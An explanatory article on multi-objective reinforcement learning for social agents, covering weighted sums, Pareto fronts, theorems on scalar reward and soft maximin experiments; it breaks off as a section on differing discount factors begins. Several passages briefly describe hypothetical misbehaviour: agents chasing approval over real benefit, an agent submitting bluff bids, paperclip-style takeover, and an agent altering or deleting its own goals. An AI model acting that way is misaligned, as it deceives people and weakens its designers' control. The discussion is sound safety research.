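# Learning agents with several social goals at once: how single-goal and multi-goal learners adapt

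## What it means for a learner to have one social goal or several

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, called a reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Most of the theory assumes a single reward, but an agent that deals with people or other agents usually has several goals. It has to complete its task and treat the other party decently, and someone may also be rating how agreeable it is. When these goals conflict, the designer has to decide which of them earn reward and at what point to combine them.

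Engineers usually combine the goals at the start. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe this process in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. An engineer assigns rewards and penalties to events, trains the agent, observes its behaviour, then adjusts the numbers and retrains it until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this "a semi-blind manual process" because the engineer sees only the results of the few settings they try.

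### One request, scored on one goal

Suppose an agent has to ask a reluctant colleague to cover a shift. Its two goals are to get the shift covered and to stay on good terms with the colleague. Each message it sends is an action, and the conversation so far is the state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing a message in each state, usually given as probabilities over possible messages.

Leave good relations aside for the moment and suppose that the agent receives a *reward* of 10 when the colleague agrees and 0 otherwise. Training pushes it to collect the largest *return*, the total of all rewards still to come, with later ones counted for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much less:

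return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a yes straight away is worth 10 and a yes two messages later is worth 8.1.

Suppose the agent can send one of two messages, with figures invented for this example. A blunt reminder that the colleague owes a favour gets an immediate yes 70% of the time. An offer to take the colleague's Sunday shift in exchange gets a yes 80% of the time, but only two messages later, after the colleague checks the calendar. The *action value* (or Q-value) of a message is the return the agent expects after sending it, which is 7 for the reminder and 0.8 × 8.1, or 6.48, for the offer. An agent rewarded for the shift alone should therefore send the reminder, but only because of the discount factor. Without discounting, the offer would be worth 8 and the reminder 7.

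*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the *advantage* of an action as its action value minus the return the agent can expect from following its current policy. If the agent currently sends each message half the time, its expected return is 6.74, so the reminder has an advantage of 0.26 and the offer has an advantage of −0.26.

Policy-gradient methods learn directly from that number. They make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also clips the update, so that at a typical setting, moving an action's probability more than 20% from its old value brings no extra gain. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a later method for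 language models, samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage relative to the others in its group (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

In a conversation, agreement comes after several messages, so the learner must work out which of them deserve credit for it. This is the problem of *credit assignment*. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), who train language agents on role-played social tasks in *Sotopia-RL*, point out that credit assignment is harder in conversation than in mathematics, where a correct answer usually needs correct steps. In a negotiation, a misleading claim may be what secured the deal.

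### One reward for each goal

The calculation so far leaves out the colleague's resentment of the reminder. Suppose the agent also receives a reward for the state of the relationship. Each action now brings a *vector* of rewards, a list with one number per goal. In the formal model that Hayes and colleagues set out, the situations, actions and discount factor stay the same, and only the reward function changes, from one number to two or more. Returns and action values therefore become vectors too. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives each goal its own discount factor, which would suit a relationship whose benefits come over months and a shift that needs filling by Saturday.

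With two more messages and some invented relationship values, the agent's options look like this:

| Message | Action value: shift | Action value: relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the colleague of the favour | 7 | −4 |
| Offer to swap shifts | 6.5 | 1 |
| Plead repeatedly | 5 | −1 |
| Drop the request | 0 | 2 |

Pleading is a mistake because the offer does better on both goals. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no available option dominates it, so any alternative that improves one goal worsens another. The reminder, the offer and dropping the request are all Pareto-optimal. Formal treatments apply the same test to whole policies. The set of Pareto-optimal policies, plotted by their values, is the *Pareto front*.

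Pareto-optimality rules out bad options but does not rank the ones that remain. Action values rank every option from best to worst when there is a single goal, but Hayes and colleagues note that they give only a partial order when there are two. Choosing between the reminder and the offer therefore requires knowing how many covered shifts a good relationship is worth. The obvious way to supply this information is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each goal's reward by a fixed weight and adds the results.

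Researchers disagree about whether an agent ever needs the vector. Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising a single number is enough to produce intelligence in general, since one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) with an example very close to the shift request, in which an agent tries to persuade another to do something while keeping its long-term trust. They think such sophisticated language use is far more likely to come from an agent with explicitly separate goals, but they did not train agents to test this.

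### Kinds of social goal

"Keeping good relations" covers several things that a designer might reward, and a learner can do well on one while doing badly on another. The agent's own aim, getting the shift covered, is the simplest. The agent needs the colleague's cooperation to achieve it, but receives the same reward however the colleague fares. A *social reward*, by contrast, depends in some way on the other party.

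A social goal can depend on the partner's welfare, such as whether a colleague who covers your shift is left worse off because they miss their child's school play. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) builds this into the agent's reward, which is the reward for its own physical goal plus a social term. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning problem.) For cooperation, the social term is the agent's estimate of its partner's reward, and for conflict it is the negative of that estimate. The paper also defines competition, coercion and exchange, where the social term depends on how the partner seems to intend to treat the agent. The agent uses estimates throughout because it cannot observe what its partner wants and has to infer it from what the partner does.

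The relationship is separate from welfare. It is shared by the agent and the colleague, and it lasts beyond the conversation. A colleague may lose a free evening without thinking less of the agent for asking, or lose nothing and still resent the agent's tone. One practical test of the relationship is whether the colleague answers the next request.

Approval is what the other party expresses, such as a thank-you, a thumbs-up or a five-star rating. It is the easiest social reward to collect and the easiest to mistake for the others. Vamplew and colleagues discuss an example from Silver and colleagues, a kitchen robot that might maximise either its user's healthy eating or the user's positive feedback. A robot that serves cake every night could get very positive feedback without helping its user eat healthily. In the shift case, an agent that uses flattery and a vague promise to return the favour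 might be thanked warmly on the day but lose its credibility a month later.

Norms also limit how the agent may act. It should not invent a family emergency, and it should not reveal why the person who was meant to work is off sick. The colleague may never discover either breach, so a reward for approval or for the relationship could fail to penalize either.

Yu and colleagues train their agents in SOTOPIA, a role-play environment that scores several of these separately. Besides completion of the agent's goal, it rates relationship maintenance, knowledge seeking, believability, secret keeping, following social rules, and financial or material benefit. A language model produces all of these ratings from a transcript, so the relationship score is limited evidence of whether two people still get on.

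### How many goals, and where they merge

Experiments on agents with several goals make two comparisons, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. The first varies how many goals earn reward. A *single-goal learner* is rewarded only for the shift, while a *multi-goal learner* is rewarded for both the shift and the relationship. The second keeps the goals the same and varies where the agent merges them.

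Three recent works compare learners that have one goal with learners that have several. Yu and colleagues train language agents on goal completion alone, or with relationship maintenance and knowledge seeking added. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) optimises groups of learners either for efficiency alone or for efficiency multiplied by equality. Because the two are multiplied rather than added, no amount of efficiency makes up for zero equality. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model an agent that must choose between an action that completes its task and one that observes a rule of conduct. They compare a policy that always pursues the task, a policy with fixed weights on task and conduct, and a policy that learns the trade-off from experience. The first two policies differ in the number of goals, while the second and third have the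 same two goals and differ in whether the trade-off is fixed in advance.

Where an agent merges its goals matters because agents "only have one body with which to act" (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022, *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*). The agent has to resolve any conflict between its goals before it acts, and it can do so in three places.

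The designer can combine the goals into one reward, so that the learner receives only a single number. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) does this for hidden-role games. Its reward is a weighted sum of terms for reading the other players, influencing them and certain events in the game, minus penalties for badly formatted output and for leaks. An agent that learns one policy from such a reward is called a *single-policy* or *monolithic* agent.

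Alternatively, the agent can estimate action values for each goal separately and then combine them. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the common version, in which the agent learns one value function per reward, adds up the values of each action and takes the action with the highest total. An agent with a separate learner for each goal is called a *modular agent*.

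The merging can also happen at the final choice. Each learner proposes only its top action, and a rule such as a fixed priority or a vote determines which one is taken.

The table of messages shows why it can matter where the goals are combined. Adding the two columns gives the offer 7.5, pleading 4, the reminder 3 and dropping the request 2, so an agent that adds action values makes the offer. If each learner instead proposes only its favourite, the shift learner proposes the reminder and the relationship learner proposes dropping the request. Neither proposes the offer, because it comes second on both lists.

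Adding rewards and adding action values give the same result if both sets of values describe the same policy with the same discount factor, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. But a learner dedicated to one goal often estimates an action's value by assuming that its own goal will govern every later choice. That assumption is false in a modular agent, so the totals can differ from those of a monolithic agent.

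Dulberg and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on where goals are merged, though it used bodily needs rather than social goals. Their agents moved around a grid and had to keep four internal levels, each fed by a different resource, close to a target. The monolithic agent learned from one reward that combined all four levels. The modular agent had a separate learner for each level and added their action values. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The monolithic agent had the same four needs as the modular one, so the experiment does not test whether having one goal is better than having four.

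The comparison between the modular and monolithic agents also doesn't completely isolate the effect of where the goals are merged, because the two agents pursued slightly different overall objectives. Each module's penalty grew with the square of its own level's distance from the target, and the modular agent in effect added these penalties. The monolithic agent's penalty was the square root of the summed fourth powers of the distances, which puts relatively more weight on whichever level is furthest from its target.

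The same group extended the comparison to a variety of environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). A 2025 review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describes those sub-agents as competing during action selection, which sounds like merging in the final choice. The 2022 agent, at least, adds the values before choosing, so it belongs with merging in the action values.

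Counting goals is also harder than it looks because a designer may reward something purely as a means to a goal. Yu and colleagues add rewards for relationship maintenance and knowledge seeking to support goal completion. In the shift example, that would mean rewarding friendliness because friendly requests get more yeses, not because the colleague's goodwill matters in itself. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* does not reward winning the game during training. The researchers only record wins, to check whether the intermediate rewards help the agent win. An experiment can thus have five reward terms and one goal, or a goal that no term rewards. Only measuring each goal separately can show which of them the agent learned to pursue.

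### What counts as adapting

The word "adaptation" has at least three meanings in this literature. In the simplest, an agent learns a fixed trade-off. The shift and the relationship each keep the same importance throughout training, and the agent gradually finds the messages that serve them best. The trade-off can be something other than an exchange rate between goals. In one of Brennan and colleagues' examples, the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in the other 20%, and the trade-off is how often to take each.

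A harder case is a change in the goals. For example, a manager might announce that staff complaints now count double, or that from Monday the agent must also keep overtime down. Hayes and colleagues distinguish this from a change in the surroundings, because every message still has the same effect on the colleague and only the importance of those effects has changed. An agent trained on one merged number has to be retrained or updated. *Multi-policy* methods instead learn a set of policies suited to different weightings and switch between them. Vamplew and colleagues argue that such an agent can adapt almost immediately, since it has been learning about every entry in the reward vector, including those that counted for little at the time. This applies when an existing goal gets a new weight, but if nobody measured overtime before Monday, no policy in the set will have taken it into account,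 and the agent has to learn about it from the beginning.

Dulberg and colleagues tested a change that doesn't quite fit either description. Halfway through training, they fixed one of the agent's four internal levels at 20, when its target was 5, so the agent could no longer earn reward from that need. The weights stayed the same. They wanted to see how well the agent would keep looking after the other three needs.

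The third kind of adaptation is to a partner who is also learning. After a few requests, the colleague may work out that holding out brings a better offer, or that the promised favours never arrive. The same message then has different odds of success from one month to the next, which affects single-goal and multi-goal learners equally. Tejwani and colleagues' agent partly handles this, since it starts with no view of its partner's goals and revises its estimate after each move. But estimating what someone wants is easier than adapting to someone whose behaviour changes in response to the agent's own.

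Learners with several goals may also lose a guarantee that single-goal learners have. A one-shot game with finitely many moves and one payoff per player always has at least one Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Vamplew and colleagues point out that when payoffs are vectors, such an equilibrium need not exist. Two agents that each weigh a task against a relationship may therefore have no stable arrangement to reach.

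## Adding goals into a single reward, and what a sum cannot express

A weighted sum lets a designer train an agent with several goals by the same methods as an agent with one. With w for each goal's weight, the agent's reward is:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

The expected return on this total is the same weighted sum of the expected returns on the separate goals, so PPO or any other standard algorithm can maximise it. The weights set the rate at which one goal trades against another, and the limits of the weighted sum come from that rate being constant. If goodwill has a weight of 2 and shift coverage a weight of 1, a point of goodwill always adds as much to the total as two points of coverage, whether the colleague is devoted to the agent or has stopped answering its messages.

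### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the shift request has new invented scores. Pressing hard gets the shift covered but wrecks the relationship, while giving up preserves the relationship but leaves the shift uncovered. Offering a swap does moderately well on both goals. The shift has weight w and the relationship has weight 1 − w.

| Message | Shift | Relationship | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
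|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press hard | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Give up | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Offer a swap | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The swap totals 4 at every weight, because 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. The better of the two extremes never totals less than 5. No weights therefore select the swap, even though it is Pareto-optimal and a sensible manager might well prefer it. (Two negative weights would put it on top, but only by penalising success on both goals.)

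An engineer who tunes weights by trial and error, as Hayes and colleagues describe, would find that the agent gives up at every w below 0.5 and presses at every w above it. No value of w could have produced the compromise, though the engineer might blame the training instead.

On a graph with one goal on each axis, the swap falls below the straight line joining the extremes, (10, 0) and (0, 10), so no weighted sum favours it. If the swap scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. Vamplew and colleagues state the general rule that when the Pareto front bends inwards, no linear weighting favours the solutions in the bend.

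### Averages and single episodes

An agent could also toss a fair coin before each request, pressing on heads and giving up on tails. Over many requests it would average (5, 5), which beats the swap on both goals. But no single request yields (5, 5), because each one ends with either the shift uncovered or the relationship ruined.

The better choice between the coin and the swap depends on whether the designer applies the standard of success before or after averaging. Suppose the standard is the lower of the two goals' scores. If the designer averages each goal's score across requests and then takes the lower average, the coin gets 5 and the swap gets 4. If the designer takes the lower score on each request and then averages, the coin gets 0 and the swap still gets 4. Researchers call the first result, the utility of the average returns, the *scalarised expected return*, and the second, the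 average utility of the episodes, the *expected scalarised return*.

A company that sends thousands of requests and tracks only quarterly totals might accept the coin flip, but the averages matter less to a colleague who got heads. Social goals often need to be judged episode by episode, since kindness to one person doesn't make up for treating another roughly. A weighted sum gives the same total whether goals are judged on average or in each episode, so the designer never has to choose between the two standards.

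The same issue arises with a single goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The second policy averages 5.5, so an ordinary learner chooses it, though a cautious designer might prefer the certain 5.

In a one-message conversation, the designer can write this caution into the reward by giving the agent the lower of the two scores at the end, which is 4 for the swap and 0 for either extreme. Longer interactions are harder, because rewards arrive a little at a time and standard methods assume a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current state and action. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on the rewards the agent has already received, and a Markov reward can't take those into account unless the state includes a record of them.

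Skalse and Abate prove a strict version of this limit. Suppose the discount factor is at least 0.5, and two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order. Then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a second constant. A designer therefore can't, for example, find a new reward whose return is the logarithm of the old return, which is a common way of modelling caution. The limit doesn't apply to the one-message conversation because only a few sequences can occur in it. Similar exceptions exist in other environments, but the designer needs detailed knowledge of the environment to use them, and the resulting reward may fail in a different one.

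### When one reward can replace several

Skalse and Abate's main result for agents with several goals concerns average returns. They define an objective as any rule that takes a policy's expected return on each goal, J₁ to Jₖ, and uses these numbers to rank all policies. A single reward expresses the objective if the expected returns on that reward put all policies in the same order, with the environment and discount factor unchanged. (Goals with different discount factors raise a separate problem.)

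Their Theorem 1 shows that if no weighted sum of the goals' rewards can express the objective, no other scalar Markov reward can either.

The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. For any reward, the expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward, so it is a linear function of the frequencies. Suppose a single reward ranks policies only by J₁ to Jₖ. Two policies with the same score on every goal must then have the same return on that reward. Skalse and Abate show that the achievable frequencies vary enough for this condition to determine the whole linear function, and a linear function that depends only on J₁ to Jₖ must be a weighted sum of them.

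The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. If each member and the group as a whole maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries over outcomes whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate could not simply reuse this result because it assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every possible lottery over them. A reinforcement learner may face infinitely many sequences of events and can produce only some of the lotteries over those sequences.

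### Rules that are not sums

Designers have good reasons to want rules other than a weighted sum. A *worst-goal* rule, which Skalse and Abate call MaxMin, ranks policies by their lowest-scoring goal. Threshold rules set a minimum score for one or more goals. MaxSat counts how many goals reach their minimum. ConSat maximises one goal provided another reaches its minimum, and ranks policies that fall short by how close they come.

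Mixtures of pressing and giving up show why no single reward can express these rules. If the agent presses with probability p and otherwise gives up, it averages 10p on the shift and 10(1 − p) on the relationship. A single reward assigns some value to pressing and some value to giving up, and the average moves in a straight line from one to the other as p rises. The line can slope up, slope down or stay flat, but it can't be highest only in the middle. All three rules need it to be:

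| Rule | What counts as best | Best values of p |
|---|---|---|
| Worst goal | The highest score on the worse-off goal | 0.5 |
| Threshold count | The most goals scoring at least 3 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Constraint | The highest shift score with the relationship at 3 or more | 0.7 |

A weighted sum also cannot express a *lexicographic* rule, or LexMax, but for a different reason. This rule puts the goals in strict order of priority and consults a lower goal only to break exact ties on the higher ones. A designer might want this for confidentiality, so that no number of covered shifts would justify even a slightly greater chance of revealing why someone is off sick. Giving confidentiality a large weight does not guarantee this. If confidentiality has a weight of 1,000 and shift coverage a weight of 1, a policy that loses 0.001 points on confidentiality and gains 2 on coverage comes out ahead by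 1. Because an agent can vary its probabilities by tiny amounts, losses that small are usually available, and raising the weight only reduces the size of the loss that a given gain in coverage can outweigh. Dropping coverage from the sum would protect confidentiality, but the agent would then have no reason to prefer the more useful of two equally discreet policies.

Skalse and Abate prove that none of the four rules can be reduced to a single reward except in degenerate cases. For example, the worst-goal rule reduces to a single reward if the same goal scores lowest under every policy. The constraint reduces to one if every policy satisfies it, since the agent can then ignore it.

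Agents can still learn these rules. Specialised algorithms already exist for lexicographic and constrained goals, and Skalse and Abate sketch a more general policy-gradient method that would directly optimise any smooth function of the goals' returns. By the chain rule, each update is still a weighted sum of the separate goals' updates, but the weights change with the agent's current performance. Under a smoothed worst-goal rule, an agent that has been neglecting the relationship would put more weight on it until it caught up with the other goals. Skalse and Abate leave building and testing such an algorithm to future work.

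### Ranking every policy, or just picking the best

The theorem requires a single reward to rank all policies correctly, which is a demanding test. If the designer only needs one particular policy to rank highest, a scalar reward is always enough, provided the policy is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. In their appendix, Skalse and Abate assign a reward of 0 to the action that the policy would take and −1 to any other. An agent with this reward would learn to offer the swap.

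To write that reward, though, the designer must already know that the swap is the right answer, in every state the agent might reach. The reward also gives −1 to both pressing and giving up, so it doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, and the reward must therefore order the imperfect policies that training might produce.

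Even if only the best policies matter, a reward cannot express some requirements. No Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the *only* optimal policy, because if a random mixture is optimal then so is each action in it. A scalar reward also cannot always make every acceptable policy optimal without making others optimal too. Suppose an agent deals with two colleagues, Ana and Ben, on alternate days, and the designer accepts only policies that press exactly one of them. For both acceptable policies to be optimal, pressing Ana must be as good as leaving her alone, and likewise for Ben, so pressing both and pressing neither are also optimal.

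Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves an abstract version of this puzzle with two rewards and a minimum for each. One reward gives +1 for each press and must total at least 2, while the other gives −1 for each press and must total at least −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total is 10 presses for pressing both colleagues, about 5 for pressing one, and 0 for pressing neither. Only the policies that press one colleague satisfy both minimums. Miura proves that enough rewards with minimums can separate any acceptable deterministic policies from any unacceptable ones, as long as the two kinds differ in what the agent does.

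A simpler fix in this example is to give the agent a memory. If the state records what the agent did the day before, a single reward for doing the opposite today produces the pattern the designer wants. The goals that a single reward can express therefore depend on what the designer includes in the state.

### The dispute over whether one number is enough

These results bear on whether a single reward could be enough for general intelligence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) supports this idea with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It learned openings, tactics and the balance between attack and defence without a separate reward for any of them. By the same reasoning, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need social skills, since it would do better if it could get young children to make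 less mess. A single goal also determines how different abilities should work together, which is an open question if each ability has its own objective.

Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a specialised case. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. A method for vectors also handles single rewards, but the reverse isn't true. They accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation and the acquisition of knowledge. They also consider whether an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution selected animals for reproduction and produced hunger, thirst and social bonding. But they argue that such an agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and that designers can more easily supply the separate rewards themselves.

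The two papers partly address different claims. A robot might well learn social skills from one reward, as Silver and colleagues suggest, and still use them in ways its designer would hate, because the reward left out what the designer wanted from them. The limits of weighted sums matter for the separate claim that one reward can express any goal, which Silver and colleagues mention in a footnote and distinguish from their own. These limits don't show that a robot trained on one reward would fail to learn social skills.

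That claim is the *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) proves exactly which conditions someone's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true, but neither confirms nor rejects the hypothesis itself. The preferences are over histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. The table gives the five conditions, with examples of how goals in the shift case could break them.

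| Condition | Requirement | A way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent | Having no view on how a covered shift compares with a lost friendship |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Letting three goals settle each choice by majority vote, which can produce a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them | Requiring a minimum average score on the relationship |
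| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | Giving confidentiality absolute priority |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before two futures scales the preference between them by a discount factor but never reverses it | Wanting to press Ben only if Ana has been left alone |

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic axioms of expected utility theory, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth. A Markov reward can match the preferences if and only if all five hold. The discount factor may vary from one event to another.

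Independence is the condition most likely to cause problems for a designer with several goals. Suppose the designer wants the highest shift score as long as the relationship averages at least 3. The swap, at (4, 4), qualifies and pressing, at (10, 0), does not, so the designer prefers the swap. If each is mixed half and half with giving up, the swap mixture averages (2, 7) and the pressing mixture averages (5, 5). Both now qualify, and the designer prefers the pressing mixture because it has the higher shift score. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals can break independence, and another to show that they can break continuity.

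This could be a reason to reject the axioms or to distrust constraints on averages. In the shift example, there is a good case for distrusting the constraint. The reversal happens only because kindness on one occasion makes up for harshness on another, and a designer who cared about each colleague would not allow that. If the designer judges each request separately by the lower of the two scores, the first four conditions hold.

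Bowling and colleagues show that when only the first four conditions hold, a single reward still works if it equals the change in the utility of the whole history so far. Such a reward may require a complete record of the past, which a limited agent might not be able to keep. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse preferences, and their framework allows the environment to generate the reward from the entire history. Their claim is therefore compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a Markov reward generally can't represent such preferences. The weighted sum of Markov rewards that engineers normally use can express much less than the scalar reward that Silver and colleagues defend.

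### Soft maximin

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested a compromise between a worst-goal rule and a plain sum. Their agent learns a separate action value for each goal. When it chooses an action, it puts each value x through a curve and adds up the results. Their best-performing curve, which they call split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), is

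f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is 0 or below

For the three messages, the formula gives pressing and giving up ln 11 + 0, or 2.40 each, and the swap ln 5 + ln 5, or 3.22, so the agent offers the swap. The first four points on a goal add 1.61 to the total, and the next six add only 0.79. The agent therefore gains most by improving whichever goal has the lowest score, but still gains something by improving the others.

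Losses weigh far more heavily than gains. A value of −4 becomes −53.6. In the earlier version of the shift request, the blunt reminder was worth 7 for the shift and −4 for the relationship. It would now score about −51.5, and the offer to swap shifts would score 2.7.

Smith and colleagues compared this agent with two others on four small grid worlds from earlier research. One adds the action values with equal weights. The other first tries to bring its safety value up to a set threshold and only then maximises performance. In each world the agents receive a performance reward and a safety reward, and the researchers score them on a third measure that the agents never see.

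In the two bottle worlds, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it holds two. Dropped bottles break in one version, while in the other the agent can pick them up again. In Sokoban, a box blocks the agent's way, and the quickest route involves shoving it into a corner from which it can't be retrieved. In Doors, the agent can take a short cut but should close the doors behind it. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 100 times. Higher scores on the hidden measure are better:

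| World | Soft maximin, during training | Threshold, during training | Equal-weight sum, during training | Soft maximin, after | Threshold, after | Equal-weight sum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

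In three of the four worlds, soft maximin did better than the threshold agent during training but ended up level with it. The clearest gain was with breakable bottles, where the threshold agent sometimes froze while holding two bottles because any step towards the destination risked dropping one. To check that the smooth curve caused the gain, Smith and colleagues rounded the soft maximin agent's values into coarse steps. Its training score with breakable bottles fell from about 6.6 to 1.4 when they rounded the safety values to the nearest 100, and to −40 when they did the same to the performance values.

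Sokoban was a clear failure. The equal-weight sum always ended with a score of −4, which fits an agent that reaches the goal quickly but leaves the box in the corner. Soft maximin averaged 4.36, which is what 19 careful runs and 81 careless ones would produce.

The results also give less reason to abandon weighted sums than the table alone would indicate, because the sum used equal, untuned weights. Smith and colleagues repeated the tests with each reward multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 100, which for a sum amounts to changing the weights. With the safety reward multiplied by 100, the plain sum finished with 36.00 and 43.62 in the bottle worlds, 43.00 in Doors and 40.00 in Sokoban, at or very near the best score in all four. So these worlds do not contain a compromise that is unreachable under every weighting.

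Soft maximin needed a smaller adjustment, since multiplying the safety reward by 10 was enough to solve Sokoban. It also did better than the sum in some worlds when the performance reward was far too large. With that reward multiplied by 100, soft maximin still scored 36.00 with breakable bottles, while the sum fell to 16.25. With unbreakable bottles, the sum scored higher, at 43.70 compared with 33.23 for soft maximin.

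A second set of experiments comes closer to the shift problem because the agent must balance two needs. One tile supplied food and used up drink, and another did the reverse. The agents' state recorded what they had collected so far. The equal-weight agent settled on one resource and neglected the other. Soft maximin alternated between them, as did MORE, an older method that uses the curve −e^(−x) and therefore gives almost no credit for large gains.

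Smith and colleagues then added a third tile with gold, which never ran down. When a visit yielded 0.1 gold, both agents almost ignored it. When a visit yielded 1.6, soft maximin spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile and MORE spent 40, and soft maximin got only a little less food and drink as a result. With a curve that keeps rising, an agent that guards against losses can still respond to an unusually good opportunity. None of these experiments includes another party, so they test how to combine goals but do not test any social goal.

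### Several goals as a safeguard

Interest in soft maximin comes largely from a safety argument. Silver and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects and might learn to persuade people to help it, or even set up a corporation to gather more. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make paperclips. In their more ordinary example, software that trades a household's solar power might learn to submit bluff bids because it is rewarded only for cutting the bill.

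In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that giving an agent several goals can protect against the flaws in any one of them. An agent that maximises human happiness alone might keep people confined but content, but a second goal of human autonomy would penalise this heavily. They connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If every goal's measure is flawed in a different way, and no goal can dominate, an agent has less to gain from exploiting any one flaw. The idea is plausible, but they state in their 2022 paper that its experiments do not test it.

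How well autonomy is protected also depends on how the goals are combined. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in happiness offsets any loss of autonomy. With a concave curve such as soft maximin's, offsetting the same loss takes a much larger gain. Neither method protects autonomy if nobody thought to include it among the goals.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with many goals may be harder to predict than an agent with one, because more goals can combine in exponentially more ways. They also acknowledge that an agent whose goals conflict strongly might have an incentive to alter or delete some of them to raise its total, and that someone has to put the goals on comparable numerical scales, or one will outweigh the others. Scaling matters especially for soft maximin, because Smith and colleagues designed the curve for values roughly between −3 and 3, and the values in their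 own test worlds ranged much more widely.

Finally, an agent with many goals and a strong aversion to losses might never act, since almost any action harms something. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help if the curve rules out an action that a plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan exists. They have tested soft maximin with only two or three goals, so it isn't clear how often an agent with dozens would have to ask.

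A commenter on the essay asked whether this was ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. Smith replied that their agent combines its goals when it chooses an action, not when it receives rewards. The difference can be large. Suppose one message loses 4 points of goodwill and a later apology earns 5. If the agent applies the curve to the total of +1, the sequence scores 0.69. If it applies the curve to each reward as it arrives, the sequence scores −51.8, because the reward for the apology doesn't offset the penalty for the first message. Pihlakas said that applying the curve to each reward makes the agent more risk-averse and is fairer to individual moments, but slows learning.

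The commenter's description is still fair in one sense, because the agent does have a single overall standard. But by Skalse and Abate's theorem, a curved standard applied to average returns generally can't be rewritten as a single Markov reward. The commenter also saw practical advantages in keeping the values separate until the agent acts, since a person can inspect them and change how they combine without retraining the agent.

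## Goals that look ahead by different distances in time

The goals in the weighted sums so far shared one discount factor. When each goal has its own, adding the goals up can produce an agent that never carries out its plans.

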